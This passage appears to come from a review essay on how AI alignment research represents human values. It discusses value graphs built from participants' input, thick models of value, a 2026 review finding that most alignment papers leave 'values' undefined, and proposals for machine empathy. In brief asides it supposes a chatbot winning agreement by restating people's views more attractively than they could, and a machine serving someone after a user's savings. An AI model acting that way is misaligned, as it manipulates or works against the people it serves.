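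About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar proportion thought the final graph was fair, even if others hadn't judged their own value the wisest. This is encouraging, but people can feel well represented without being represented accurately, as the research on adolescents and their parents suggests. The chatbot might have won people's agreement by putting their views more attractively than they could. A stronger test would be whether the descriptions predicted people's later choices, or whether close friends could recognise them from the descriptions. Klingefjord and colleagues also didn't train an AI on the graph, leaving that to future work.

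Edelman and colleagues propose a wider range of methods, which they call thick models of value. Such a model would represent why someone values something and how her values support one another, which a list of preferences does not. It would also separate values from passing tastes. If a user asked for help with her health, for example, an assistant might work out that she wanted energy and joy more than a very long life. Some researchers already write principles for AI systems in ordinary language, but Edelman and colleagues think this is too vague because people can read the same principle differently.

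They describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. It also risks missing some values, because they want a model to pick out those that most people would recognise as legitimate, such as love and responsibility. Most people might not see a legitimate value in refusing a life-saving transfusion, although for some Jehovah's Witnesses it is one of the most important choices they will ever make.

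Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. They searched for papers that cited four influential ones that all involve training AI on human preferences, so we would expect preferences to be common in the sample. Still, it is surprising that so many papers about values leave the term undefined. The review diagnoses this problem in more detail than it develops a theory of value, and it outlines alternatives only briefly.

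In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a machine that could model people's feelings without having anything at stake itself would be like a psychopath, who supposedly understands suffering but isn't moved by it. The evidence only loosely supports that picture of psychopaths. They propose making machines vulnerable to harm, so that the machines could learn to respond to harm to others as something bad. But a machine with something to lose might also become more selfish, just as people who share another's pain sometimes leave to end their own. In 2024, Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom took a more favourable view of machines that express empathy without feeling it, partly because such machines don't get tired of listening. Neither argument shows what would make a machine give people's values their proper weight. A machine could feel something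 like pain and still mistake a Jehovah's Witness's calm refusal of blood for a minor preference, or it could listen to her tirelessly while working for someone who wanted her savings.
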